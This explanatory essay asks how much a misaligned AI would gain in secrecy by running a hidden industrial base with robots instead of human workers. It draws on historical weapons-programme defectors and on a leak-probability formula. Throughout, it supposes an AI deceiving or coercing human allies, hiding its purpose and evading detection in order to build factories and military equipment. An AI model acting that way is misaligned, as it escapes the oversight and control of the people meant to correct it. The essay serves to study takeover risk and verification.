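# Concealing an industrial base run by robots: what the absence of human defectors changes

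## What is a robot-run industrial base, and what would it gain from having no human workers?

An automated industrial base is a set of mines, power plants, factories and data centres that AI systems and robots operate and maintain, with few or no people on site. AI risk researchers discuss such bases mainly in connection with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system would need its own industry before it could do without humans, and it would have reason to build that industry where humans could not find it and shut it down.

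Secret programmes have often come to light because somebody who worked in them talked. Robots do not defect or confide in their families, so a base that runs without people would surely be somewhat easier to hide than the secret weapons plants of the past. How much the AI would gain is harder to settle, because workers are only one of the ways outsiders learn about a hidden site, and because it is unclear whether the base could operate with no people at all.

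### The scenario

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, described one version in a 2022 essay, in which the AI systems are no cleverer than people but very numerous. He supposes that a developer uses 10^30 computing operations to train the first human-level system, and that each copy then needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The same amount of computing could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, which would leave an AI with little need to hire human engineers.

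The AIs in Karnofsky's account do need somewhere safe to run. Their copies sit on servers that humans own, and most of the servers are in a few places that humans could attack or switch off if they saw the danger. The AIs therefore look for an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories, do research, and build robots and military equipment without interruption. They use deception, threats or honest promises to win over human allies, who acquire the land and rent the machines. On paper the headquarters is human property, and Karnofsky expects that the authorities would find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. He calls the account speculative.

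Karnofsky's headquarters still has a handful of well-placed insiders, people who know of a hidden programme because they work in it or for it. Every ally who signs a lease knows something and could repeat it. Karnofsky also allows for people who help without understanding whom they are helping, and they would have less to tell.

The case with no human workers comes from *Self-sufficient AI*, by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026). She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, and the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres to hold them. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary abilities at the time,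 but thought they would more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate that date in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra chose the milestone because of its link to extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency would also bring about their own end.

Cotra thinks AIs might reach this point partly by manipulating or coercing people into supplying the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. But she mainly expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment to automate themselves as fast as they can, because automation will be quicker and cheaper. Karnofsky also expects humans, seeking profit, to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous. In that case companies would run the robot factories openly, and a misaligned AI would need to hide only its intentions.

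A hidden base could thus be far from self-sufficient, buying its chips from outside, and a self-sufficient industry could be publicly known. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra suggests some weaker milestones, including how many people a given population of AIs would still need and how much expertise those people would require. These measures are more useful for studying secrecy, because each person the base needs might reveal it.

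### Where outsiders get their information

Information about a secret site comes either from people (human intelligence) or from instruments (technical collection). Technical collection covers satellite images, heat and radiation sensors, intercepted messages and hacked computers. Arms-control treaties call much of this "national technical means". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, uses the term for satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. The draft also includes a promise, borrowed from a Cold War missile treaty, that neither party will interfere with the other's national technical means.

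Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists the human sources as "whistleblowers, spies, and loose-lipped accomplices". A slightly finer division is useful here:

- A defector leaves a programme or a state and tells its opponents what he or she knows.
- A recruited agent stays in the job and reports secretly to an intelligence service.
- A whistleblower reports the programme to an authority or the press, out of conscience or for a reward.
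- An interviewed worker answers an inspector's questions and may give the secret away without meaning to.
- A careless talker tells a friend, boasts, or posts a photograph.

States can encourage some of these people with money, asylum and secure ways to report, none of which would influence a robot. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses the American securities regulator as a model. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He adds that an offer of asylum could include the whistleblower's family. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) pairs asylum with reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

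Interviews can work even if the worker does not want to help. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that employees could agree on a lie beforehand but might struggle to tell it convincingly. They group interviews with whistleblowing and the work of national intelligence agencies as "personnel-based" verification, which they consider strong because large groups find it hard to collude without somebody disclosing or leaking. In published lists of contributors to AI models, they count 287 names for the language model GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and such lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A careful violator would confine the secret to a few people under close watch. A robot workforce would extend this precaution by leaving no human workers who could reveal the secret.

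Automating a factory does not remove every person who could report on it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists local residents as potential whistleblowers, alongside employees and contractors. Someone who lives beside the access road can see lorries at night without having a pass to the site, and has signed no secrecy agreement.

### Existence, scale and purpose

A programme may try to hide that it exists, how large it is and what it is for. Instruments are much better at revealing its existence and size than its purpose. A large plant occupies land and gives off heat, and an analyst who has found it can measure its buildings but must often infer what goes on inside. Baker describes satellite images of a building whose size, location, heat and security all fit a uranium enrichment plant. Such images justify suspicion, but an innocent explanation usually remains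 possible, so inspectors need more definite evidence before they can confidently accuse a government.

Data centres pose the same problem even when no one is trying to deceive observers. Epoch AI, a research group that maps American data centres from satellite pictures and public records, acknowledges gaps in its data. Some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them, and sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* includes a statement that even after a perfect analysis of a known site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

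A worker can often tell outsiders the fact they are missing, because he knows what the line produces, where the crates go and what the managers told him to say to visitors. Documents sometimes reveal such facts too, as when shipping papers contradicted Syria's account of why its atomic energy agency had bought a mineral. But documents help only if someone who is already suspicious reads them, whereas a defector may come forward unprompted.

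If the owner is a misaligned AI, the absence of human workers deprives investigators of less information than it would in a state weapons programme. Scientists in such a programme generally know what they are building, whereas perhaps no human knows the AI's purpose. Builders might believe they were working for an ordinary mining firm. They could still reveal the site and its size, and they might have noticed oddities such as an absent owner or a product with no customers, but they could not reveal a plan that nobody had told them about.

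### A related argument about coups

The argument closest to the claim about hidden bases appears in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought argues that rulers have always needed other people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and a broad workforce to produce, and this dependence spreads power through society. AI workers that obeyed one person would end the dependence.

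One route to a coup in Forethought's report is secretly building a private army. Forethought reasons that building a significant military force now takes many people a long time, so others would notice and stop the attempt well before the army could challenge a national one. Once AI can do both the mental and the physical work, design and manufacture could proceed without humans, which would make secrecy "far easier" because there would be no workers to blow the whistle.

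This argument groups together two checks that human workers provide, refusal and disclosure. A soldier who refuses to fire can stop a coup even if the whole country knows about it, and a technician who followed every order can still expose a programme afterwards by talking. Only disclosure affects how long a base stays hidden. Forethought bases its case about disclosure on the size of the workforce, without counting how often large workforces have given secrets away.

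The report concerns human plotters, who would find concealment easier than a misaligned AI in one way and harder in another. A head of state or a company chief can own land, sign contracts and misuse a procurement budget under cover of a legitimate office. A misaligned AI has no such standing and must borrow it from human allies or fake it. But a human plot always includes at least one person who knows its purpose and may confide in an aide, whereas no human needs to know the AI's purpose.

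Forethought's own illustration of the route involves little secrecy. A company automates its work, takes in trillions of dollars and openly builds factories and multi-purpose robots on an enormous scale. When officials worried about its monopoly move to split it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of small drones. Everyone knows roughly how large the factories are, but their purpose changes late and quickly, so an insider would have little to report before then.

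### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case for a long-hidden base looks like this:

1. Insiders have been a main route by which hidden programmes came to light. This is a claim about history, and the test is what insiders revealed about such programmes in the past. How the chance of a leak depends on the number of people also matters, because a route that works only with thousands of workers tells little about a base with ten.
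2. Automation removes the insiders. That depends on how close a base could come to needing no people, counting contractors and suppliers as well as staff.
3. The remaining routes do not make up for the loss. The answer turns on what purchases and shipments would still reveal, what physical traces would remain, and whether the machines themselves could become sources.
4. So a base without people stays hidden longer than the same base with people. The open question is how much longer.

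Evidence for the premise about history is easy to find, but its strength is hard to measure. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies have done more to lead international inspectors to undeclared nuclear sites than the inspectors' own procedures have. But intelligence agencies use satellites as well as spies, so the finding does not show how much human sources contributed.

Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken personnel-based verification, but they think people may stay on as leaders, overseers, and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They have a state or a company in mind. A misaligned AI would have no use for human leaders or overseers, so construction and maintenance would be the most likely reasons to keep people.

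The premise about the remaining routes is the most contestable. Scher writes that AI systems are "considerably harder to detect than human researchers", which seems to favour the hidden base. But he is writing about research, which can be physically tiny. He cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known language models took fewer than eight high-end chips, or the equivalent, to develop. A copper mine cannot be made that small. Scher also sees an advantage for the inspectors, since monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way, but this applies only to systems the inspectors know about.

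However, Baker and colleagues note that human sources also protect the technical methods, because defeating those methods has so far taken people. A state that wanted to cheat a monitoring device on its chips might need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them could reveal the scheme. If robots did the concealing as well as the manufacturing, technical collection would lose that protection. Adding up the remaining detection methods at their present strength would then overstate what investigators could still detect.

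Even if all the premises hold, having no human workers could gain the AI little time. If satellite analysts would have found the base's power plant and understood its purpose in the second year, the AI gains nothing from the absence of a defector who would have come forward in the fifth. But if the plant is in full view under a plausible company name, and only an insider could have explained its purpose, the absence of a defector might delay discovery by years.

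## What did insiders reveal about hidden programmes in the past?

Insiders have exposed several secret weapons programmes, but they were seldom the first sign of one. In the best-known cases, foreign governments already suspected that a programme existed, and the insider told them its size, its purpose or how close it had come to a usable weapon.

### The Soviet biological weapons network

Biopreparat, a Soviet network that developed and made biological weapons, is the closest known precedent for a hidden industry. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Over the next two years, its leaders created Biopreparat under the cover of civilian biotechnology and medicine. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 in the Defence Ministry's own germ-warfare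 plants. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), the weapons analyst Amy Smithson also puts the whole workforce at about 65,000, but she assigns only about 30,000 to Biopreparat, 15,000 to the Defence Ministry and 10,000 to institutes working on crop and livestock diseases. Her figures rely on the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, so what outsiders know about the size of the workforce comes largely from insiders.

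Few of these people could have described the whole programme. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, and found it odd that their managers forbade them to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Those who rose further learned the truth in stages. At the second level of secrecy they heard that their work would defend the country against an American programme. At the third they learned that it was offensive, and at the fourth they learned about particular weapons. Even then, most did not know everything their own institute did. They lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, the KGB watched them constantly, and only a handful could travel abroad.

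Western intelligence agencies collected hints of a Soviet germ-weapons programme for decades. Captured German files and aerial photographs pointed to a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, but an American report of 1965 declined to classify it as one, partly because the test grids looked small and the airstrip crude. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, which killed dozens of people downwind. Four Soviet informants described the aftermath to the Americans. The most important was a doctor who treated victims, compared notes with colleagues and realised that the symptoms did not fit the official explanation of contaminated meat. A plant run by robots would have had the same neighbours and local hospitals, so a leak from it could still have produced such a witness.

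During the 1980s, American intelligence reports named at least seven military sites and identified the council that supervised the programme. Many officials doubted these reports. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they had gone beyond the evidence too often. A senior British official had called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk release.

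Vladimir Pasechnik was much harder to dismiss. He directed a Biopreparat institute of about 400 people in Leningrad and had realised only after it opened that it belonged to a weapons programme. In 1989, fifteen years after Biopreparat began, his superiors let him travel abroad for the first time, to sign a contract with a French equipment maker. He went to the British embassy in Paris instead. The programme he described was about ten times larger than Western governments had supposed. His account also overturned the belief, which Smithson attributes to both the British and the Americans, that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

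Britain and the United States used his information to press for access, and a joint team secretly visited the first Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Soviet staff had memorised cover stories and hidden whatever equipment they could move. The visitors still saw explosive chambers for testing aerosols and far heavier biological containment than the stated research required. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had ordered weapons work to resume once the visits were over. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in January 1992 and promised to close the programme.

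Alibek defected to the United States later that year. He was one of the few people with access to the entire programme, so he could describe its genetic engineering, its production capacity and the plans for using its weapons in war. His first questioners were more interested in counting weapons than in hearing about new kinds of germ, and one army scientist dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy". American officials began to accept it after a veteran of America's own abandoned germ-weapons programme joined the interviews. Sergei Popov, another Biopreparat scientist, had been in America for eight years before intelligence officers questioned him.

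What these men knew would have been hard to learn with instruments. The factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten fermenters, each four storeys high, and could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Apart from some recognisable bunkers, nothing on the outside showed what was inside. An insider could tell analysts which buildings mattered. Smithson also points out that the analysts had more than eight million square miles of Soviet territory to search.

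It is hard to judge how much longer Biopreparat would have stayed hidden without Pasechnik. Yeltsin's admission came little more than two years after the defection, and the collapse of the Soviet state might have produced it anyway. But the collapse was luck for the investigators, and during it Moscow's generals were asking Alibek and his colleagues for arguments that would persuade Yeltsin to keep the programme and go on hiding it. Even with the defectors' information, outsiders did not gain access to every site. Davis wrote in 1999 that Western experts had been unable to visit the Defence Ministry's sites, and according to Smithson, Russia has never let outsiders into the core ones.

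### Taiwan and Israel

Chang Hsien-yi spied for the CIA for years before he defected. During that time he rose to deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, where the government was secretly trying to acquire the means to build a bomb. The Americans had long suspected this and had intervened against the work in the 1970s. Chang could tell them what had survived or restarted, including a small plant for extracting plutonium.

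Chang sent his family ahead to Japan and, in January 1988, failed to return from a holiday. Accounts differ on whether he brought documents with him. Researchers who later studied the programme concluded that Taiwan was then a year or two from being able to complete a bomb. President Reagan insisted that Taiwan shut the programme down, and since 1988 Taiwan's official position has been that it will not develop nuclear weapons.

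By then Taiwanese scientists had been at work for nearly twenty years, so Chang did not end the secrecy early, but he let the United States act before there was a weapon. An agent who stays in his job can report each change as it happens, which a government watching a slow programme needs more than a defector's single account of what he knew when he left. The CIA still refuses to discuss the case. Histories of hidden programmes probably give agents less credit than they deserve, because a successful agent may never become known.

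Israel's nuclear programme was already partly known when Mordechai Vanunu spoke about it in 1986. The United States had revealed the reactor near Dimona in 1960, and the Israeli government had said it was for peaceful research. By the 1980s foreign governments widely assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons. Vanunu, a former technician at the site, gave the *Sunday Times* a detailed account of plutonium production there and photographs from inside the plant. Experts who examined his material for the newspaper concluded that Israel might have made 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had believed.

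Vanunu therefore revealed the programme's scale and gave strong evidence of a purpose that others had inferred. His disclosure changed little in practice. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and Israel kept both its weapons and its policy of neither confirming nor denying them. The United States could close Taiwan's programme because Taiwan depended on American protection and the American government was willing to use that leverage. Nobody applied comparable pressure to Israel, although Vanunu's evidence was public and Chang's was not.

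### Iraq before and after Hussein Kamel

By the time Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995, UN inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that it had produced germs for war. The Iraqi government made further, dramatic confessions within days of his flight, and the case is often cited as a triumph for defectors.

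The programme was small. Smithson estimates, mainly from interviews with inspectors, that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on it. Some teams were tiny, such as the eight people who made botulinum toxin at a converted plant at Taji. An early attempt in the 1970s had failed, and the programme restarted in the mid-1980s. Israeli and American agencies were issuing warnings by the end of that decade, but with few details. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft bombed several suspected sites, including a baby-milk factory that had no part in the programme, but did not bomb the main germ factory, Al Hakam, because nobody had identified it.

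After the war the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. Some of its inspectors concluded on their first biological inspection that the Iraqis were lying. Iraq barely changed its story for four years, maintaining as late as March 1995 that ten people had done a little defensive research. By then UNSCOM was asking about growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, because Iraq had imported about 40 tons of it and could not credibly account for it all.

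The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* dates the end of the cover-up of production to early 1995, when UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence it could not refute. Iraq's leaders were plainly worried by then. In Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995), a translated record from 5 February, they consider how Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, might interpret the biological file. Events then moved quickly, and the order of them matters. Most of these dates come from the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995):

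- 1 July: Iraqi officials admitted that the programme had been offensive and had produced large quantities of two agents, but denied putting them into weapons.
- 4 August: They submitted what they called a full, final and complete disclosure, and repeated the denial.
- 7 August: Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan.
- 17 August: Iraq withdrew the disclosure and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.
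- 20 August: An Iraqi general sent Ekéus to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house UNSCOM found boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents, with microfiches, computer disks and photographs.
- 22 August: Ekéus and two colleagues interviewed Kamel in Amman for about three hours, as UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records.

Iraq admitted to the filled weapons five days before the inspectors interviewed Kamel. Saddam's ministers probably expected Kamel to tell the inspectors everything and wanted to speak first. They claimed that he had hidden the information from them too, which allowed them to confess without admitting that they had lied. An insider who leaves can therefore force disclosures before he says anything, because his former colleagues know what he could reveal.

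The defection also widened the inquiry beyond biology. Iraq had claimed that its work on the nerve agent VX lasted from April 1987 to September 1988 and never went beyond laboratory scale. The new documents showed that the work had begun by May 1985 and continued until December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made the agent on an industrial scale. The documents also recorded at least $100 million of undeclared purchases. The United Nations called the documents, together with Iraq's admission that it had not destroyed them all, one of the most significant breakthroughs in four years of work. Kamel's departure had brought out the papers, and inspectors could use them to check what Iraqi officials were now saying.

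Smithson's study describes the Soviet and Iraqi programmes under the same headings: social setting, motives, organisation, science and safety, military doctrine, and visibility. She draws on declassified intelligence, UN reports, visits to 16 Soviet sites, and interviews with over 100 Soviet weapons scientists, a few Iraqi ones and dozens of UNSCOM inspectors. She lists defectors, the exchange of visits and later American disarmament projects as the means of confirming the Soviet programme, but only UNSCOM's inspections for the Iraqi one.

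In both countries, she finds, Western agencies missed visible signs. They also relied on some misleading ones. American analysts choosing targets in Iraq looked for fences, guard towers and large air-handling systems, but Al Daura, the country's only manufacturing plant with high-level biological containment, had no conspicuous security. The study covers two dictatorships whose programmes were both eventually exposed, so it can help explain how each became visible but cannot be used to estimate how often such programmes stay hidden. Germ weapons are also unusually easy to disguise, because breweries use fermenters too and a few hundred litres of anthrax fit in a room. Mining and steelmaking need far more space and a great deal of power.

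### What ordinary workers could tell

Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel were senior men who knew their organisations' purpose. Most workers at an industrial base would operate machines, drive lorries or pour concrete. Intelligence services have learned a good deal from such workers, particularly those who had no choice about where they worked.

From the late 1930s the German army developed the rocket later called the V-2 at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Britain got its first hint of the work in November 1939 from an anonymous German letter, the Oslo Report, but did little about it. In March 1943 hidden microphones picked up two captured German generals talking about rockets. Over the following months conscripted labourers from Luxembourg and Poland smuggled out descriptions of the site through resistance networks, and analysts found the rockets in reconnaissance photographs. The Royal Air Force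 bombed Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943. Many of the bombs fell on the camp where foreign labourers lived, killing hundreds of them.

The foreign labourers could report where buildings stood and what large objects went in and out, which made the photographs easier to interpret. But they did not discover the rocket programme, and the British would have had the photographs and the microphones without them. The German authorities had brought them in because they were short of labour, even though this put people with good reason to hate them inside one of their most secret sites. The owner of a hidden base run by robots would not have to choose between a shortage of labour and that risk.

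The largest effort to collect this kind of knowledge was Project Wringer. After the Second World War the Soviet Union kept large numbers of German and Japanese prisoners in labour camps, where they helped to rebuild the country, and it began to release them in 1946. The US Air Force realised that these men had seen the inside of Soviet industry, which it knew little about. DPMO's *The WRINGER Collection*, a guide by the Pentagon office that searched for missing servicemen, reports that Air Force staff interviewed over 300,000 former prisoners in the American zone of Germany between 1947 and 1956, an average of more than a hundred every working day. The Air Force ran a similar programme in Japan, and the declassified reports fill 1,350 boxes in the US National Archives.

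Few of the men had held secrets in the usual sense. They ranged from common labourers to highly skilled technicians, and nearly all could remember at least the outlines of the places where they had worked. One man's memory of a furnace or a railway siding was of little use, but several men who had been in the same town could correct one another. According to DPMO, scholars of the Soviet period have remarked on how detailed and accurate the reports are. DPMO is interested in sightings of American prisoners, and it does not say how many factories the Air Force learned about from the men or would otherwise have missed.

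Wringer suggests that an industrial base would have many human sources, each of whom knew little. Such sources can describe a site's location and scale better than its purpose, so their reports partly duplicate satellite photographs. The Air Force had no satellites in 1947, so prisoners provided information that satellites can now partly supply. That information was also late, because prisoners could describe a factory only after the Soviet government let them go home, sometimes years after they had last seen it. Modern investigators would lose less from the absence of labourers than the Air Force would have lost then, although a furnace worker can still report what is quietly taken out of a building.

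### False insiders and silent ones

A human source can also lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany told German intelligence that his country was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his reports to the Americans, who gave him the code name Curveball but had almost no chance to question him themselves. In a 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological programme was active and larger than before 1991, and described seven mobile production units, six on lorries and one on rails. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, made the mobile laboratories a prominent part of his case for war at the United Nations on 5 February 2003.

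After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team sent to look for the weapons, found no credible evidence of mobile laboratories and no active biological programme. As Smithson recounts, a presidential commission reported in 2005 that the claim about the laboratories had rested on this one defector. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

The story of mobile laboratories had been plausible because Iraq had hidden a real programme for years and, according to Davis, Biopreparat had set out to develop mobile plants for producing germs and filling weapons. The story also explained why inspectors and satellites had found nothing, so their failure could not count against it. An account of a hidden robot factory would be just as hard to disprove if it came from a single person whom nobody could cross-examine.

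Kamel, by contrast, told the UN in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections started, and the Iraq Survey Group's findings later supported him. Yet the governments that quoted his revelations about the programme gave much less weight to his statement that the weapons were gone. The cases of Kamel, Curveball and Alibek suggest that intelligence agencies judged insiders partly by how well their accounts fitted what the agencies already believed. This makes human sources less valuable to investigators, so a hidden base would gain less by having none.

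Insiders may also never get the chance to speak. In *Protected Speech*, a Brookings Institution article, Michael Levi (2004) argues that they are least free to speak in the countries that most worry other governments. If Vanunu had worked in a North Korean, Iranian or Syrian programme, Levi writes, he would never have had the chance to reveal anything. Scientists there may have no safe way to dissent, and their families may suffer if they find a way to speak. In 1991 Iraq had its germ-weapons scientists sign a document that threatened them with execution if they revealed how far the work had gone. Levi proposes that the treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons should oblige every member to permit free interviews with its scientists and to accept a quota of whistleblowers and their families from other countries.

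The historical cases support him up to a point. None of the 65,000 people in the Soviet programme brought the West a senior insider's account of it until 1989. But repression has not stopped defections altogether. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* notes that even Iraq and North Korea have had high-level defectors, and that a government can never be certain its people will stay loyal. The people who got out were often privileged. Pasechnik's superiors trusted him to travel to France on business, Kamel was probably the second most powerful man in Iraq, and Chang was a colonel who could take a holiday abroad. Travel restrictions are harder to apply to directors than to technicians, and directors know more.

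Although Levi wasn't considering automation, his argument implies that replacing human workers with robots removes more risk of disclosure where people are free to talk. A base in a democracy, with a free press and channels that pay whistleblowers, would be hard to staff secretly with humans, so its owner would gain a great deal of secrecy by using robots. Under a government that already watches its workers, opens their post and holds their families hostage, replacing them with robots removes a smaller risk. A misaligned AI allied with a repressive state might therefore gain relatively little secrecy from robots, though it would then depend on that state's officials to keep quiet.

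The National Academies also makes the strongest general claim for human sources, calling human intelligence the "surest way" to locate a secret store of nuclear weapons or of the materials for them. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads, the store would need few staff and little traffic, and instruments can detect the radiation only from about 100 metres or less. Mines, smelters and power stations have none of these advantages for concealment, so the judgement does not fully apply to an industrial base. It applies better to the rooms inside such a base where the machines might be making something unexpected.

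### The cases compared

Outsiders had already suspected each programme that the main insiders described. The insiders added details about scale, purpose or progress, and sometimes enough proof for a government to act on what its analysts had been telling it. The argument for a long-hidden base gives insiders a larger role than this, treating them as a main way such programmes come to light.

| What the insider added | Case | What outsiders already had | What followed |
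|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and purpose | Biopreparat: Pasechnik (1989), Alibek (1992) | A suspected test site, the Sverdlovsk outbreak, reports on at least seven military sites | Visits to seven sites; Russia's admission in 1992 |
| State of progress | Taiwan: Chang (1988) | Suspicions strong enough for American intervention in the 1970s | The United States had the programme closed |
| Scale, with proof of purpose | Dimona: Vanunu (1986) | A reactor known since 1960 and a general belief that Israel had weapons | Israel imprisoned Vanunu and kept its weapons |
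| Scale, and the filling of weapons | Iraq: Kamel (1995) | Iraq's admission that it had produced germs for war | Further admissions and half a million pages of documents |
| Layout and activity | Peenemünde: foreign labourers (1943) | The Oslo Report and a bugged conversation | The RAF bombed the site |
| Locations and output | Soviet industry: returned prisoners (1947–1956) | An openly acknowledged industry with few known details | Over 300,000 interviews |
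| A false account of existence | Iraqi mobile laboratories: Curveball (before 2003) | A past programme that Iraq had concealed | The claim became part of the case for war |

The table includes only cases in which an insider is known to have spoken. It leaves out programmes that investigators found by other means, agents whose work is still secret, and any programme that nobody has found, so it cannot show what proportion of hidden programmes insiders expose.

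## How does the chance of a leak depend on the number of people?

The more people who know a secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. Cutting the workforce of a hidden base from 30,000 to 1,000 might give its owner nearly all the secrecy benefit of automation, or the owner might have to remove the last hundred people as well. Finding out which requires an estimate of how often people who share a secret expose it.

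### Grimes's formula

The best-known estimate comes from Grimes (2016). *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* argues that NASA could not have faked the moon landings, and drug companies could not have hidden a cure for cancer, because too many people would have had to keep quiet.

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in a given year. One person keeps quiet for the year with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, everyone keeps quiet with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person exposes the secret is

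φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of fatal leaks per year, and assumes that they arrive at random but at a steady rate. The chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

This risk includes only defections, whistleblowing and blunders by insiders. Discovery by outsiders would add to it. When pN is small, φ is almost equal to pN, so the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A hundred people keeping a secret for a century then run about the same risk as a thousand people keeping it for ten years.

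Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting L to one half gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N), which he treats as a lower bound.

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA), lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff, which gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶.
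- In the Tuskegee study the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment from them. Grimes used 6,700 people and 25 years, which gives 4.20 × 10⁻⁶.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory went on using unsound methods for six years after one of its scientists, Frederic Whitehurst, began to complain about them. With 500 people, p is 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

Grimes used the lowest value, about four in a million per person per year. His *Correction* (2016), published five weeks later, changes neither this value nor the formula for a workforce of constant size.

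### What the numbers imply for a base

The table shows the formula's results for a secret kept for ten years, first at Grimes's lowest leak rate and then at a rate a hundred times higher. The results illustrate how the formula behaves and are not forecasts for any real base.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in ten years, p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | The same, with p a hundred times higher |
|---|---|---|
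| 10 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 68% | over 99.9% |

At the lower rate, nearly all the reduction in risk comes from shrinking a large workforce. Going from 30,000 people to 1,000 cuts the chance of exposure from 68 per cent to 4 per cent, while removing the last hundred people lowers it by less than half a percentage point. An AI that had automated most of its base would face little risk of a leak from the few remaining technicians.

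The higher rate might apply if intelligence services were looking for the base and offering its workers money and asylum. Nobody has measured how much such offers raise the leak rate, so the factor of a hundred is arbitrary. It is not outlandish, though, because Grimes's figure for the FBI laboratory is 60 times his lowest and implies a 21 per cent chance that a secret kept by 100 people is exposed within ten years. At the higher rate, cutting the workforce from 30,000 to 1,000 achieves almost nothing, because the secret comes out either way. The owner gains only by removing the last thousand people, and going from a hundred to none lowers the chance of exposure by 33 percentage points.

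Grimes chose the lowest value to favor the conspirators, so if a plot of 400,000 people fails even on that estimate, the conclusion is safe. But when the question is what a base gains from having no people, the same choice may make human workers look more discreet than they are, and so understate the benefit of replacing them.

### How far to trust the leak rate

The values of p are calculated from guesses about how many people knew each secret. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) points out that Grimes's figure for PRISM includes everyone at the NSA, even the janitors, when only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about it. If 300 people knew, the same arithmetic gives a leak rate a hundred times higher, 4.09 × 10⁻⁴. The right-hand column of the table may therefore describe ordinary people whom no foreign service is trying to recruit,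 if N counts only those who know something worth revealing.

Another bias instead makes p too high. Grimes could sample only secrets that had come out, and secrets that last would have lower leak rates. Robbins makes this objection, as does the philosopher Hagen (2022) in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. Hagen adds that nobody can correct for the bias, because nobody can list the secrets that people are still keeping. Grimes concedes that the sample may be biased but thinks his other choices outweigh the bias. He also mentions how quickly even a small conspiracy like Watergate came to light, but that example has the same bias as his sample, because Watergate also came out.

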